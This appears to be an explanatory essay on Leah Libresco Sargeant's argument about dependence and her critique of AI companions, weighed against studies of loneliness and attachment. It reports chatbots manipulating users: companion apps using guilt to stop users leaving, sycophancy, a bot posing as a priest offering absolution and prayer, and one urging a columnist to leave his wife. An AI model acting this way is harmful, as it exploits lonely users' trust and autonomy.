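# Leah Libresco Sargeant on AI companions and chatbots as substitutes for relationships

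## Who is Leah Libresco Sargeant, and what does she mean by dependence?

Leah Libresco Sargeant is an American Catholic writer on religion, feminism and family policy. Her central argument is that human beings need one another at every stage of life, a condition she calls dependence, and should not be ashamed of it. She also criticizes AI companions, the chatbots that companies build or market to act as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. It is not obvious how the two positions fit together, and the answer has much to do with what she means by dependence.

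Sargeant studied political science at Yale, where she was an atheist and a keen debater, and she converted to Catholicism about a year after graduating in 2011. Early in her career she worked in California at the Center for Applied Rationality, a start-up in the rationalist movement. The movement is a loose, mostly online community that tries to improve human reasoning by correcting for cognitive biases. In *The Connector*, a profile for the magazine Arc, East lists guarding against harm from intelligent AI among that community's causes. He credits her faith with pulling her out of the orbit of "tech-right ideology".

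She later wrote news for the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight and ran campus debates for Braver Angels, which stages arguments across party lines. She then analysed work and family policy at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. The Niskanen Center's *Leah Sargeant* page now lists her as editorial director of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, which works on areas including infrastructure, immigration and science policy.

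Sargeant's first book, *Arriving at Amen* (2015), is about Catholic prayer. *Building the Benedict Option* (2018) is a practical guide to gathering friends and neighbours into small Christian communities. Between that book and *The Dignity of Dependence* (2025), she started Other Feminisms, a Substack newsletter about how to argue for women as women, without treating them as defective men. Gracy Olmstead interviewed her about a month after its 2020 launch, when some 350 people had signed up. East later put the number at more than 5,000. Sargeant posted on a Monday and published the best reader replies on the Thursday of the following week. She told Olmstead that she dreamed of one reader becoming godmother to another's child after they had met in the comments, so she did not object to people meeting online.

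### The argument of *The Dignity of Dependence*

In *A State That Supports Families, or a State-Shaped Family?*, a published exchange with the political theorist Rita Koganzon, Sargeant names two errors that the book attacks. The first is that women can be men's equals only by being interchangeable with them. The second is that people are autonomous, so needing someone interrupts the proper way of living. Her argument against autonomy is the one relevant to chatbots.

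Sargeant considers dependence over a whole life. Everyone begins as a baby, and nearly everyone ends in somebody's care. In between, there may be a few years when a person is healthy and employed, has no children, and has parents who are still well. She told Keating in the interview *The Dignity of Dependence* that people treat this short period as normal and the rest of life as a kind of failure. In *Episode 12* of Arc's podcast, she used a thought experiment to show Oppenheimer what is wrong with this view. If autonomy is the ideal, the best possible life belongs to a man who reaches 35 with no one depending on him and is then hit by a truck, because he has escaped marriage, ageing parents and his own decline. She concedes that nobody recommends this, but thinks the ideal implies it. Her alternative is a life in which need rises and falls and the person is fully a person throughout.

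Sargeant told Keating that she was continuing the work of the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. She likes that the title of his book *Dependent Rational Animals* puts "dependent" first, because people know they are dependent before they know anything else about themselves, and they remain dependent even when they can no longer reason.

Some early readers wanted her to say "interdependence", which sounds more dignified because everybody gives as well as takes. She refused because, as she explains in Catholic World Report's *"Feminist manifesto" by Catholic author focuses on the dignity of dependence*, she meant to include people who are unable to give anything back, as most of us will be at some point. Dependent people, in her view, do not have to earn help. She cares just as much about being needed. Front Porch Republic's *The Dignity of Dependence*, a favourable review, highlights a passage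 in which a single man tells her that he would like to be "a gift of self" to somebody and that it sometimes hurts to have no way to do so.

Sargeant argues that if designers and employers picture an autonomous user, they will build a world that fits badly for anyone who gives or needs care. She extends the term "hostile design", which usually refers to things like spikes on park benches to keep homeless people away, to jobs, laws and machines. She argues that women run into the problem first because pregnancy exposes them to another person's need in a way that men can avoid, so men can pretend to be autonomous for longer. On the Mere Fidelity podcast episode *The World Is The Wrong Shape For Women with Leah Sargeant*, she pointed out that seat belts still suit male bodies, and that a crash-test dummy with a woman's pelvis might appear in 2028. One of her legal examples is that disabled adults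 on Supplemental Security Income, an American welfare benefit, can lose money if their parents make them dinner.

Sargeant argues that people will accept help with a difference as long as no one can see it. Her most revealing example is a dispute in college basketball over where to paint the women's three-point line. A closer line would suit shorter players, but many women prefer to share the men's line, even though they make fewer shots from it, because every spectator would take a second line on the same floor as a sign that women needed an easier game. Women also play with a smaller ball, and nobody objects because the two balls aren't seen side by side.

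She is suspicious of many assistive devices for the same reason. Her main example is the breast pump, which helps a new mother but also lets an employer treat her need as her own affair. Such tools leave the mother's load "just manageable enough that it can be written off as doable alone", a phrase quoted in Religion & Liberty Online's *We Are All Dependent—And That's Our Strength*.

Sargeant wants employers and government to make room for people's needs. Employers would cross-train staff and keep workloads a little below the maximum, so that work can continue when someone has a baby or is bereaved. She told Keating that one maternity leave is a major disruption in a firm of four but routine in a team of thirty. Government would provide support such as a $2,000 payment at a child's birth, and child care vouchers that a mother could use to stay at home with an infant.

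For everybody else, dependence means asking for help. Sargeant tells her audiences to ask someone, within a week, for help with something they could have done themselves. People who ask only in emergencies make every request frightening, both for themselves and for the friend who has to answer. Offering help is not enough, because the giver stays in the superior position, so somebody has to be the first to ask for it. When she travels, Sargeant asks friends to have her household over for dinner, although a delivery app could provide the meal and the request is, as she says, rude. Her friends then feel free to ask for things too.

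She bases this on an idea from the anthropologist David Graeber's book *Debt*, that a purchase ends a relationship. Once a buyer has paid for a book, she and the seller need never meet again, but a borrower has to come back and say what she thought of it. Sargeant and a friend used to split the bill at their monthly dinner. After reading Graeber, they took turns paying and tried to forget who was ahead, so that there was always a reason for another dinner.

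She applies the same idea to clearing snow, suggesting that parishes keep a list of single young men who will dig out elderly neighbours. A paid stranger with a snowblower would clear the drive just as well, but the community would not have looked after the elderly person, and the young man would not have learned what his strength is for.

One of the Mere Fidelity hosts pressed Sargeant on kinds of dependence that stop people growing. She answered with an idea from Montessori schooling, that everyone, strong or weak, should spend some time at the edge of what they can do. She added that people who love others will want to give as well as receive. This is a rough test of healthy dependence, because a person can use it to keep growing while she depends on someone, but not to decide whom, or what, it is good to depend on.

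### What the reviewers objected to

Several reviewers think the book relies on Catholic premises that it does not defend. Koganzon says so in The New Atlantis' *Who Wants Populist Family Policy?*. East, who admires Sargeant, finds her weakest when she takes a position without showing how Catholic teaching supports it. Rachel Roth Aldhizer, herself a believer, also wanted the theology spelled out in her review for Mere Orthodoxy, *The Presence of Christ in Our Dependence*.

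Sargeant answered Aldhizer and two other reviewers in November 2025, in *Leah Sargeant Replies*. She wrote that she had deliberately kept the book's argument narrow so that secular readers would not dismiss it. She holds that anyone can see that human beings cannot stand alone, as part of the natural law, meaning the moral truths that reason can reach without revelation. She considers Christianity indispensable at the next step, when a person has to decide whether dependence is a cause for despair or an invitation to love. This division seems fair, but a reader without her faith may accept that everyone needs help and still see no dignity in needing it.

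Koganzon's main objection is political. The book reminds her of the "ethics of care" of the 1980s, when the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the feminists who followed her set relationships and need against a male ideal of impartial reason. In Koganzon's account, that argument ended up serving socialists, because once need is the guiding principle, it is hard to say why the family and not the state should meet it. Sargeant replied that she revived the old argument "because it is true". She wants government to remove obstacles to care between people who already have ties, and to leave as much as possible to those closest. Koganzon still saw no boundary that would keep the needs of the whole world out of the family.

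The objections that matter most for loneliness are more practical. In the Institute for Family Studies' *A New Book Makes the Case Against the Machine*, Amelia Buzzard doubts that giving without keeping count can last outside families, churches and similarly close communities. She expects that elsewhere it would divide people into burned-out givers and greedy receivers. Pennings, in *Review of The Dignity of Dependence* for Sydney's Catholic Weekly, thinks Sargeant romanticises care and says too little about exhausted carers, neglect and abuse, and the growing number of people who have no close family to turn to.

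Neither of Sargeant's two published replies addresses that last point. She has partly addressed it elsewhere, in the snow-shovelling list and in 2020, when she told Olmstead that workers should be able to take a day off to make soup for a friend who lives alone and has the flu. But the sick person in that example already has a friend, and advice to ask for help assumes that there is somebody to ask. People who have nobody to ask are the ones an AI companion might seem to suit best.

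### AI companions and the companies that sell them

AI companions and general-purpose chatbots run on much the same technology, a language model that produces replies from statistical patterns in text. They differ in what the company builds around the model and what it promises. A companion usually has a name and a personality, and its purpose is the relationship. A general-purpose chatbot helps with many tasks, though some people also use it for company. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) put Replika and Character.AI in the first group and ChatGPT and Claude in the second, but they argue that the distinction becomes less clear in use. Developers train models towards replies that people find warm and empathic, and a user who came for practical help may start to confide. The system responds, but "without reciprocity, vulnerability, or accountability". This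 can lead to emotional reliance, the habit of turning to a chatbot for comfort or company.

Companies that sell AI companions advertise what a lonely person lacks, someone who is always there and always kind. For years Replika's home page offered "the AI companion who cares", always ready to listen and always on the user's side. Character.AI instead gave its users a huge cast of characters to talk to, many written by other users. Users of either product don't have to do favours for it or worry about being a nuisance.

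Futurism (October 2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reported that Character.AI had announced its bankruptcy on October 12, after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. According to TechSpot (November 2026), in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, the officials objected to letting a buyer have the company's records of private conversations. In early December a bidder won the platform at auction for a little over $32 million, around three per cent of its old valuation, subject to a court's approval. Character.AI (December 2026), in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, said that the service would keep running and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The case shows that a user's companion, and the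 record of what he told it, can be sold in a bankruptcy, though one company's collapse under litigation does not show that demand for companions has disappeared.

### The puzzle

Sargeant urges her audiences to admit their needs and ask for help. Someone who tells a chatbot that she is lonely has done both, and has stopped pretending to be self-sufficient. Because Sargeant finds no shame in need, readers might expect her to welcome anything that meets it, especially for people with nobody else to call.

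Sargeant's book hints at why she might object to relying on a chatbot. *The Dignity of Relational Beings* (Weber, 2026) quotes her passage on why people prefer a tool to a person: "because the tool cannot stand in judgment of the user's needs". She was writing about tools in general, so we can only infer that she would say the same of a chatbot. If she would, the privacy that makes it easy to confide in a machine would count against it, because it hides the need from everyone who might have met it. But a lonely person could reply that she has hidden nothing, since no one was looking, so this argument may not fully explain why Sargeant, who defends dependence, objects to relying on a chatbot.

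## What does she argue against AI friends and partners?

Sargeant's fullest argument about a chatbot concerns "Father Justin", which answered questions about the faith in the character of a priest. Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched it in April 2024. Within two days, after heavy criticism, the organisation stopped presenting the chatbot as a priest and promised to bring it back as a friendly layman. Sargeant argued in *The Defrocking of Father AI*, published in First Things, that this was not nearly enough.

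She had written about ChatGPT in colleges for the same magazine a year earlier. Neither essay is about AI romance or apps sold to lonely people, so her case against AI friends and partners is partly an inference from them and her wider work. But Father Justin did offer to be its users' friend, and she objected to that more than to the chatbot's mistakes.

### Why she objected to Father Justin

The Catholic Answers chatbot made embarrassing mistakes. It told a journalist from The Pillar, a Catholic news site, that Gatorade was valid for baptism. When users asked about the words of confession, it offered them absolution, which only a priest can give. Sargeant doubted that Catholic Answers could soon make it reliable when much larger companies were struggling to control their own models. Chatbots have become far more accurate since then, so this part of her argument is now weaker. But her main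 point was that a chatbot cannot be a catechist, a teacher of the faith.

Sargeant argues that people who ask what the Church teaches are always also asking, usually without saying so, whether Jesus loves them. They can't put that second question to a chatbot, because the answer is another person's presence. A chatbot that acts as though it cares gives a counterfeit answer, which Sargeant says "demeans the seeker". Her example is a bot that offers to pray for its new "friend", a promise it cannot keep.

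Changing the chatbot's character does not help, since a computer pretending to be a layman is still pretending to be somebody. She does not object to people looking things up, but she distinguishes consulting a reference work from having a conversation, in which people hope to be known. That distinction is hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots. Someone who asks ChatGPT what the Church teaches about purgatory may want only an encyclopedia-style paragraph, but ChatGPT may well reply in a warm tone and offer to talk further. Sargeant's argument implies that the warmth is the problem.

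A friend asked Sargeant whether a Catholic chatbot might still have some use. He said that some questions feel too personal to ask face to face, and that some people are afraid of looking stupid or do not want to impose. These are also reasons to confide in an AI companion. Sargeant replied that the articles Catholic Answers already publishes would serve a shy enquirer better than a false friendship. She added that someone who fears she is wasting people's time deserves to hear that she is not, and will believe it only from somebody who makes time for her and "looks at her with love".

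This reply only partly works. An article cannot look at anyone with love either, so reading one brings the shy enquirer no closer to the person who is supposed to reassure her, and Sargeant does not explain how she would get from the article to that person. The best reason to prefer the article is probably that it does not imitate a person, so a reader who finishes it knows she has not yet talked to anybody.

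### ChatGPT as a symptom

Sargeant's earlier essay, *Cheating with ChatGPT*, appeared in First Things in spring 2023, when universities were hiring surveillance companies to catch students who used the chatbot in exams. Their software counts how often a student blinks or looks away from the screen. Sargeant thought the universities were treating a symptom. In her view, students cheat because they value the grade and the degree more than the material, and colleges have encouraged them by treating them as customers buying a credential.

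Her most telling example is a condolence note that administrators at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College used ChatGPT to write to students after a mass shooting at another school. She found their decision easy to understand, because official prose of that kind already reads like "the work of a human trying to erase any trace of humanity". She also mentions in passing that ChatGPT can write love letters "without any sentiment". Mind Matters' *More Than Cogs in an AI Machine* (2023), a short, favourable response from a news site about AI, likewise put much of the blame on career-minded education.

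In Sargeant's 2023 essay, ChatGPT takes a place in an institution that had already become hollow. In her 2024 essay, the chatbot does the damage itself by taking over a task that still means something. Both accounts can be true, since a bad college and a parish are different places, but they lead to different expectations about loneliness. If AI companions are like ChatGPT in a bad college, people use them because many friendships have already shrunk to pleasantries that a machine can produce, and getting rid of the apps would leave their users as lonely as before. If they are like Father Justin, they draw people away from somebody who would have been glad to hear from them. Sargeant does not choose between these accounts in either essay, and there are probably users of both kinds.

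### What the user loses

The double question applies fairly easily to AI companions. Someone who tells a companion about her day may want advice or distraction, but she may also want to know whether she matters to anybody. In Sargeant's account, people answer the second question by setting aside time for her. This works because their time is limited and they could have spent it on something else. An AI companion is available to every user at every hour, so its attention doesn't show that this user matters. If so, the constant availability that companies advertise makes the comfort empty. Sargeant does not spell out this last step, but her argument seems to depend on it.

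She argues that only a person can give the answer, but she assumes that the user is asking for it. She uses the word "always" about people who approach the Church, and it is surely too strong for people who open an app, some of whom just want to pass the time. She also assumes that pretence demeans people even when they recognize it. That is not obvious, because a reader who cries over a novel knows that the characters are invented, and few people would say the novel has demeaned her. Sargeant could reply that a chatbot can offer to pray for its user, which a novel cannot do.

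In Sargeant's view, a user could feel much better after talking to a chatbot and still have received a counterfeit, so her argument about Father Justin is not a prediction that users will feel worse. Her reasoning about cheating does lead to a prediction. When she taught statistics at the King's College in New York, she used to tell her students that a cheat who got away with it would gain a few tenths of a grade point, but would also have practised ignoring her conscience, which would make it easier to ignore the next time. By the same reasoning, somebody who takes every problem to a chatbot is practising not asking people for help, and will find it harder to ask them later. Researchers could test that prediction, though Sargeant has not applied her reasoning about cheating to emotional reliance in either essay.

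### How much she blames the design

Sargeant says little about attachment design, meaning product choices such as memory, flattery or appeals to stay that strengthen a user's bond with a chatbot. She blames Catholic Answers for launching a program that posed as a person and talked of friendship and prayer, but she does not discuss how a company might profit from keeping somebody talking. Her closest reference to AI romance is a joke about tech companies having to stop their chatbots from breaking up reporters' marriages, probably a reference to the Microsoft chatbot that urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife in 2023. She uses it as an example of poor control and does not discuss what it would be like to want a chatbot to declare its love.

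Her book supports further arguments, though only by inference. In a passage East quotes, she complains that carmakers blamed women for sitting too close to the steering wheel, as though they did it on a whim, when the car's design left them no choice. She would presumably object in a similar way if a company defended its AI girlfriend by saying that users freely chose to spend their evenings with it. She also complains that products for managing women's bodies have to be "silent, slimline, and secret" so that they don't inconvenience anyone else, a description that fits a companion app on a phone well.

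But a breast pump, one of the products Sargeant has in mind, isn't designed to keep its owner pumping. Her theory of design explains why a lonely woman's relatives might be relieved when she finds an app, since they can stop worrying about her, but not why she might find the app hard to put down. To explain that, Sargeant would need to address what the company earns from each extra hour of use, which she doesn't do in either essay.

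She would probably also object to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and praise the user more than is warranted. East reports that Sargeant has always taken it as a compliment when someone tells her she is wrong, because it means that person cares whether she believes something false. A chatbot that goes along with whatever its user says never gives the user that compliment. Sargeant's Montessori principle, that people should work at the edge of their ability, supports the same objection.

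### What happens to the people nobody asks

The most distinctive part of Sargeant's argument is that when Catholics let a machine answer a seeker's questions about the faith, they shortchange themselves as well as the seeker. She asks how believers will remember the reason for their hope if they are not looking for chances to share it and welcoming questions. Her premise is that people sustain a belief partly by explaining it to others. If a chatbot answers the questions, believers get less practice and in time know their own faith less well.

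She makes this case with a rhetorical question and a quotation from a saint, and offers no evidence that what she describes happens. She also assumes that the time or confidences people give a chatbot would otherwise have gone to other people. But people may have typed some questions to Father Justin that they would never have asked a priest.

Still, the premise fits much of what she says elsewhere. Most of her statistics students did not love mathematics, so she gave them a different reason to learn it. One day a friend or parent would be seriously ill, and a little statistics would help them follow the doctors, ask questions and look after the patient. Listening to a frightened friend is also a skill, and people may never learn it if their friends take their fears to an app.

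East's profile also suggests what Sargeant might say about AI partners. She told him that she is still tempted to treat her body as "a mech suit for my brain", and that she can chatter to her husband about a book on eels without noticing how exhausted he is. She can correct this small failing because he is visibly tired. An AI partner has no body and never needs to sleep, so its user would have no occasion to learn to notice such things. Sargeant does not make this argument, but it would fit her view of marriage as a place where two people need things from each other.

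### What she would do instead

Catholic Answers defended its chatbot by saying that, as long as AI was around, it might as well serve the Kingdom. Sargeant replied that not every tool can be used for good, and that many need "prolonged prayer and investigation" before anyone can tell whether they can. She would therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a tool.

Sargeant judges a tool by what it frees people to do. She uses a washing machine so that she has more time to play in the dirt with her daughters. A chatbot that answers seekers' questions fails this test because it takes over the work that other tools should make time for. Other cases are less clear. A daughter who asks a chatbot to explain her father's scan before they see the consultant has skipped the statistics class, but she may then listen better and ask better questions, which is what Sargeant wanted for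 her students.

She wants college professors to ask for "something that only the students can give" and to persuade students that the course is worth taking. She wants the Church to have people who will seek out and welcome questions. This is all advice to institutions and the people in them. Neither essay proposes a law, an age limit or a rule about what a chatbot may say, though her book has plenty of proposals for government.

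### A bad night

An invented example, not one of Sargeant's, helps show who gains and loses. Tom learns he is going to lose his job, and at eleven that night he can't sleep. His friend Mike has a new baby and gets up at six, so Tom doesn't want to wake him. Instead, he opens a companion app and types for forty minutes. The app's replies are kind and its questions are sensible, and eventually he falls asleep.

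Tom has gained company and some rest, which is consistent with Sargeant's argument, but he has not found out whether Mike would have answered the phone. Mike has gained a night's sleep, which is worth a lot to the father of a new baby, but he has missed Tom's news and the chance to be the person Tom calls. He may also feel less free to ring Tom when the baby is ill, because Sargeant thinks people become comfortable asking for help after someone has asked them for it. Neither man now owes the other anything, so by the reasoning she takes from Graeber, the friendship has one less reason to continue.

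A single night like this does the friendship almost no harm. If Tom does this every time, Mike will come to think he never has any trouble, and Tom will go on believing that Mike is too busy.

Suppose instead that Tom uses the app to calm down and tells Mike everything at lunch the next day. The app has done roughly what the washing machine does, and most of Sargeant's objection disappears, though she might still dislike its pretence of friendship. Or suppose that there is no Mike, so no friend has missed anything and no friendship has weakened. Her claim that the app cannot show Tom that he matters to anyone remains, but nobody else would have shown him that night either.

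## Do the evidence and the case for AI companions bear her out?

Nobody seems to have published a defense of AI companions that replies to Sargeant's essays and names her. But several of the researchers who have studied AI companions and the writers who see some good in them have tested things she takes for granted, though they were not answering her.

### Are users worse off?

For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and analysed chat logs that 237 of them donated. Nature Human Behaviour published the final version in August 2026. Only 11.8 per cent of these users gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51 per cent used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with one. Those who came mainly for companionship reported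 lower well-being than the rest, with a regression coefficient of −0.48 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was wider among those who used chatbots heavily or confided in them a lot. In the survey answers, heavier use overall was associated with higher well-being, so time on the app alone does not seem to be the problem.

A survey taken at one moment can't show whether unhappiness or chatbot use came first. Unhappy people may turn to chatbots for company, and the unhappiest may use them most and tell them most. That would produce the same pattern even if chatbots did no harm, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for company. One user recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked a chatbot to be a "pretend parent", and that unhappiness plainly did not start with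 the chatbot. Stanford (2026) was less careful in its announcement, writing that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse", which the survey cannot show.

Researchers have to assign chatbot use at random to find out what effects it has. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues randomly assigned online workers in 2023 to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness on a 100-point scale fell from about 34 to 27 after the chatbot and from 38 to 31 after the person. It did not change significantly after YouTube and rose among those who did nothing. In further experiments, the relief recurred over a week of daily chats and came largely from feeling heard.

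The chatbot group in the 15-minute experiment had only 54 people because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly because of one confusing question. The results held when those people were included. A bigger limitation is that the researchers measured loneliness immediately after the chat. Sargeant could also accept the finding and still call the comfort counterfeit.

Longer trials are less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester students either texted a fellow student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Chatting with Sam improved students' mood more than journaling did, but didn't reduce their loneliness any more.

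Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of kind words does not explain the result. Students were more likely to respond in kind to a person, and the lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that this difference explains it, because with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". This is her interpretation, but it fits Sargeant's view that people need to be needed.

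In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People felt better straight after talking to the warmer versions, but a month of this had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. Those who discussed personal and emotional matters ended up in slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 of a standard deviation) than those who discussed politics.

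The largest trial found that personal conversations with AI left people lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one such conversation a day for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov's report for Fortune, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026), puts the sample at 12,365 and adds that participants found the conversations pleasant.

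Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) gave reasons why daily chats might help and why they might hurt, so the trial was not designed only to find harm. The trial relied on participants' own reports of how many days they chatted, and the researchers never saw the conversations. They designed it to detect effects as small as 0.06 of a standard deviation, so a statistically significant effect could still be small. The control group had no daily task, so any effect could come from dwelling on one's problems for 28 days, which keeping a diary might also prompt. Participants could choose any tool, including ChatGPT, so the trial mainly tested general-purpose chatbots, and not all participants were seeking company.

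Loneliness and chatbot use probably reinforce each other. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, the study found only the reverse effect, with disconnected people turning to chatbots.

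AI companions therefore do provide short-term relief, but nobody has shown that it leads to less loneliness after several weeks of use. Sargeant's argument about Father Justin depends only on the comfort lacking something that people provide, and the student trial is the best evidence for this.

### Does the design build attachment?

The evidence that chatbots can be designed to make people attached to them is stronger than the evidence that they cause lasting harm. Kirk and colleagues directly adjusted one model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned people to them. On scales from 0 to 100, people with the warmer versions scored about six points higher than people with the colder ones on both sadness when conversations ended and desire to seek AI companionship in future.

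Meanwhile, people's enjoyment faded. In the first session they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only four points. About 23 per cent of all participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person would develop this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. Moderate warmth created the strongest attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was not far below that level. Memory, an obvious way to make a chatbot seem close, made almost no difference.

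Companies may produce some of this unintentionally. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on people's reactions to single conversations, where warmth is most appealing, and suggest that this may also explain sycophancy.

Some apps pressure users to stay when they say goodbye, which is harder to see as an accident. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps, chat briefly and then say it was leaving, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user there, for example through guilt or hints about what the user would miss. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5 and Replika at 31. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never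 used such pressure.

The same researchers tried such lines on 1,161 American adults at the end of a 15-minute chat. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average, compared with 98 when the chatbot said it wanted "to say one more thing". Curiosity kept the second group there, while pushier lines made people angry enough to write back. Enjoyment did not explain either response. About three-quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it, including one who told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too".

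That participant was being considerate to a program that cannot feel slighted, and on a commercial app the company would have gained from it. Sargeant does not mention farewells, but this shows well why somebody might find pretended friendship demeaning. Still, spending an extra minute or so with a new chatbot is not attachment, and many users leave without saying goodbye. In Flourish's records, only 11.5 per cent of conversations contained a goodbye.

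Flourish suggests that a company can sell a companion without manipulating users into staying, which would satisfy a critic who objected only to manipulative design. Sargeant's objection to pretence would presumably still apply, so she can't rely on the worst apps to support it.

### Do chatbots displace people?

Sargeant claims that when someone turns to a chatbot instead of a person, the people who might have been asked lose something too. This depends on displacement, meaning that users give chatbots time or confidences they would otherwise have shared with people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for displacement in *Living with AI Companions*, surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, the users most involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

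This is consistent with displacement, but the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether that time had fallen or had always been low. The links were also weak, with standardized coefficients of around 0.15 in size, where 0 would mean no link. Nearly 63 per cent of the original users did not return, mostly because they had left the survey platform, and heavy users were less likely to come back than light ones. One of the clearer findings was that people who used chatbots intensively at the start, whatever their reason, used them more for company a year later. So a user may gradually come to rely on a chatbot emotionally without having set out to find a friend.

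The French trial is better evidence of displacement, because the researchers randomly chose who was asked to talk to a chatbot. That group ate more dinners alone and, according to Osmonbekov, spent less time with friends and family. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, guessed that an AI conversation might sometimes prolong brooding and leave a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. If he is right, even short chats could reduce the time people spend with friends. But participants chatted for only four weeks, and did so because they were asked to, so the results may not apply to people who choose to use chatbots for years.

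None of these studies surveyed the users' friends. Zhang and colleagues come close to Sargeant's argument in their discussion, where they write that when users turn to AI companions, others "also lose opportunities for interaction, support, and shared experiences". Like Sargeant, they reached this conclusion by reasoning, since they surveyed only the users. They also did not measure whether users told people less about their troubles, or found it harder to ask people for help after a year of asking a machine. Sargeant's reasoning about cheating predicts the second change, which remains untested.

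### People with no company to lose

A chatbot can't displace relationships a person doesn't have. The psychologist Paul Bloom makes the case for AI companions for people who have nobody in a New Yorker essay, which the research society ISPR excerpts in *AI is about to solve loneliness. That's a problem* (2025). Rich people can pay for company, he writes, but there isn't enough money or manpower to give every lonely person a sympathetic ear, day after day. Pets help some people, though not everyone can look after one. Without a chatbot, a housebound widow who has outlived her friends may have nobody to talk to, and calling the chatbot a counterfeit doesn't change that.

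A little evidence supports him. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, though she does not say whether it had a comparison group. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger told Fortune that such a chatbot won't replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing". Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student trial, also thinks AI companions might be valuable for isolated elderly people, who have fewer chances to meet others than students do.

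In the Character.AI survey, by contrast, users with few close friends and relatives had lower well-being, and using chatbots for company did not appear to make up for it. This is only a correlation, and the sample was young, so it should not settle whether a chatbot would help a widow of 85.

Loneliness is unpleasant, but it also prompts people to look for company and mend their friendships. Bloom worries that a machine that relieved loneliness might remove that motivation too.

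Sargeant has not answered this argument in her essays, so we can only infer her reply. She would probably say that scarce attention is a fault in how people live, which parishes and neighbours can correct with arrangements like her snow-shovelling list. She would surely insist that the widow has a claim on human company even if she can give nothing back. But a list takes time to organize, and the widow is alone now. Bloom's worry gives Sargeant a better reply, especially if she extends it to the family. A daughter who knows that her mother has somebody to talk to may feel less need to ring, though this reply fails if the widow has no such daughter.

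### Neglect that came first

Defenders can also argue that it seems unfair to blame chatbots for people's isolation, since people had already stopped visiting each other before chatbots came along. Garofalo and Vecchione (2025), in *All the Lonely People*, asked people who used chatbots for companionship or emotional support when they turned to them. They repeatedly heard "When I'm alone," and many people described doing so late at night. This only partly supports the argument, since a person who is alone late at night may still have friends who are asleep.

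Sargeant already accepts much of this, since she treated ChatGPT in colleges as a symptom. She would probably answer, though this is again an inference, that the app works like the breast pump and lets a family or parish treat a lonely man's need as his own problem. The neglect may well have come first, but the app could still make it easier to continue. Researchers could test this by counting visits and calls from relatives before and after someone starts using an AI companion.

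### Adults who choose their comforts

A third defence applies whether or not users are isolated. Adults spend evenings on television, whisky and bad novels without having to show that this improves their friendships. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, agrees with Sargeant that companion chatbots cannot care about anyone and so cannot be ideal friends. But Tiberius points out that many human friendships also fall short of the ideal and are still useful or enjoyable, and she thinks chatbots help some people get better at talking to their human friends.

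Users often say they are glad of the company. De Freitas and colleagues collected 14,440 reviews of Replika. Almost a fifth mentioned loneliness, and these averaged 4.73 stars, compared with 3.96 for the rest. But people who stayed lonely and gave up on the app may not have written reviews.

This defence is strongest when people know what they are choosing and can stop when they like. The French participants enjoyed conversations that left them lonelier, so enjoyment is a poor guide to a conversation's effect. Some of the British participants came to want the chatbot more even though they liked it less, and an app that pressures users to stay interferes with their choice. The defence also does not cover children, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) singles out young users as a concern because they take to AI companions so readily.

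The appeal to choice mostly fails as an objection to Sargeant, though. Neither of her essays asks for a ban, so she can let adults choose and still tell them they are choosing badly. She would probably add that a lonely man's choice also affects the friend he doesn't call. A defender of choice could reply that the friend has no right to hear his troubles. Sargeant could agree, since she urges people to ask their friends for help but doesn't claim that friends owe it to them.
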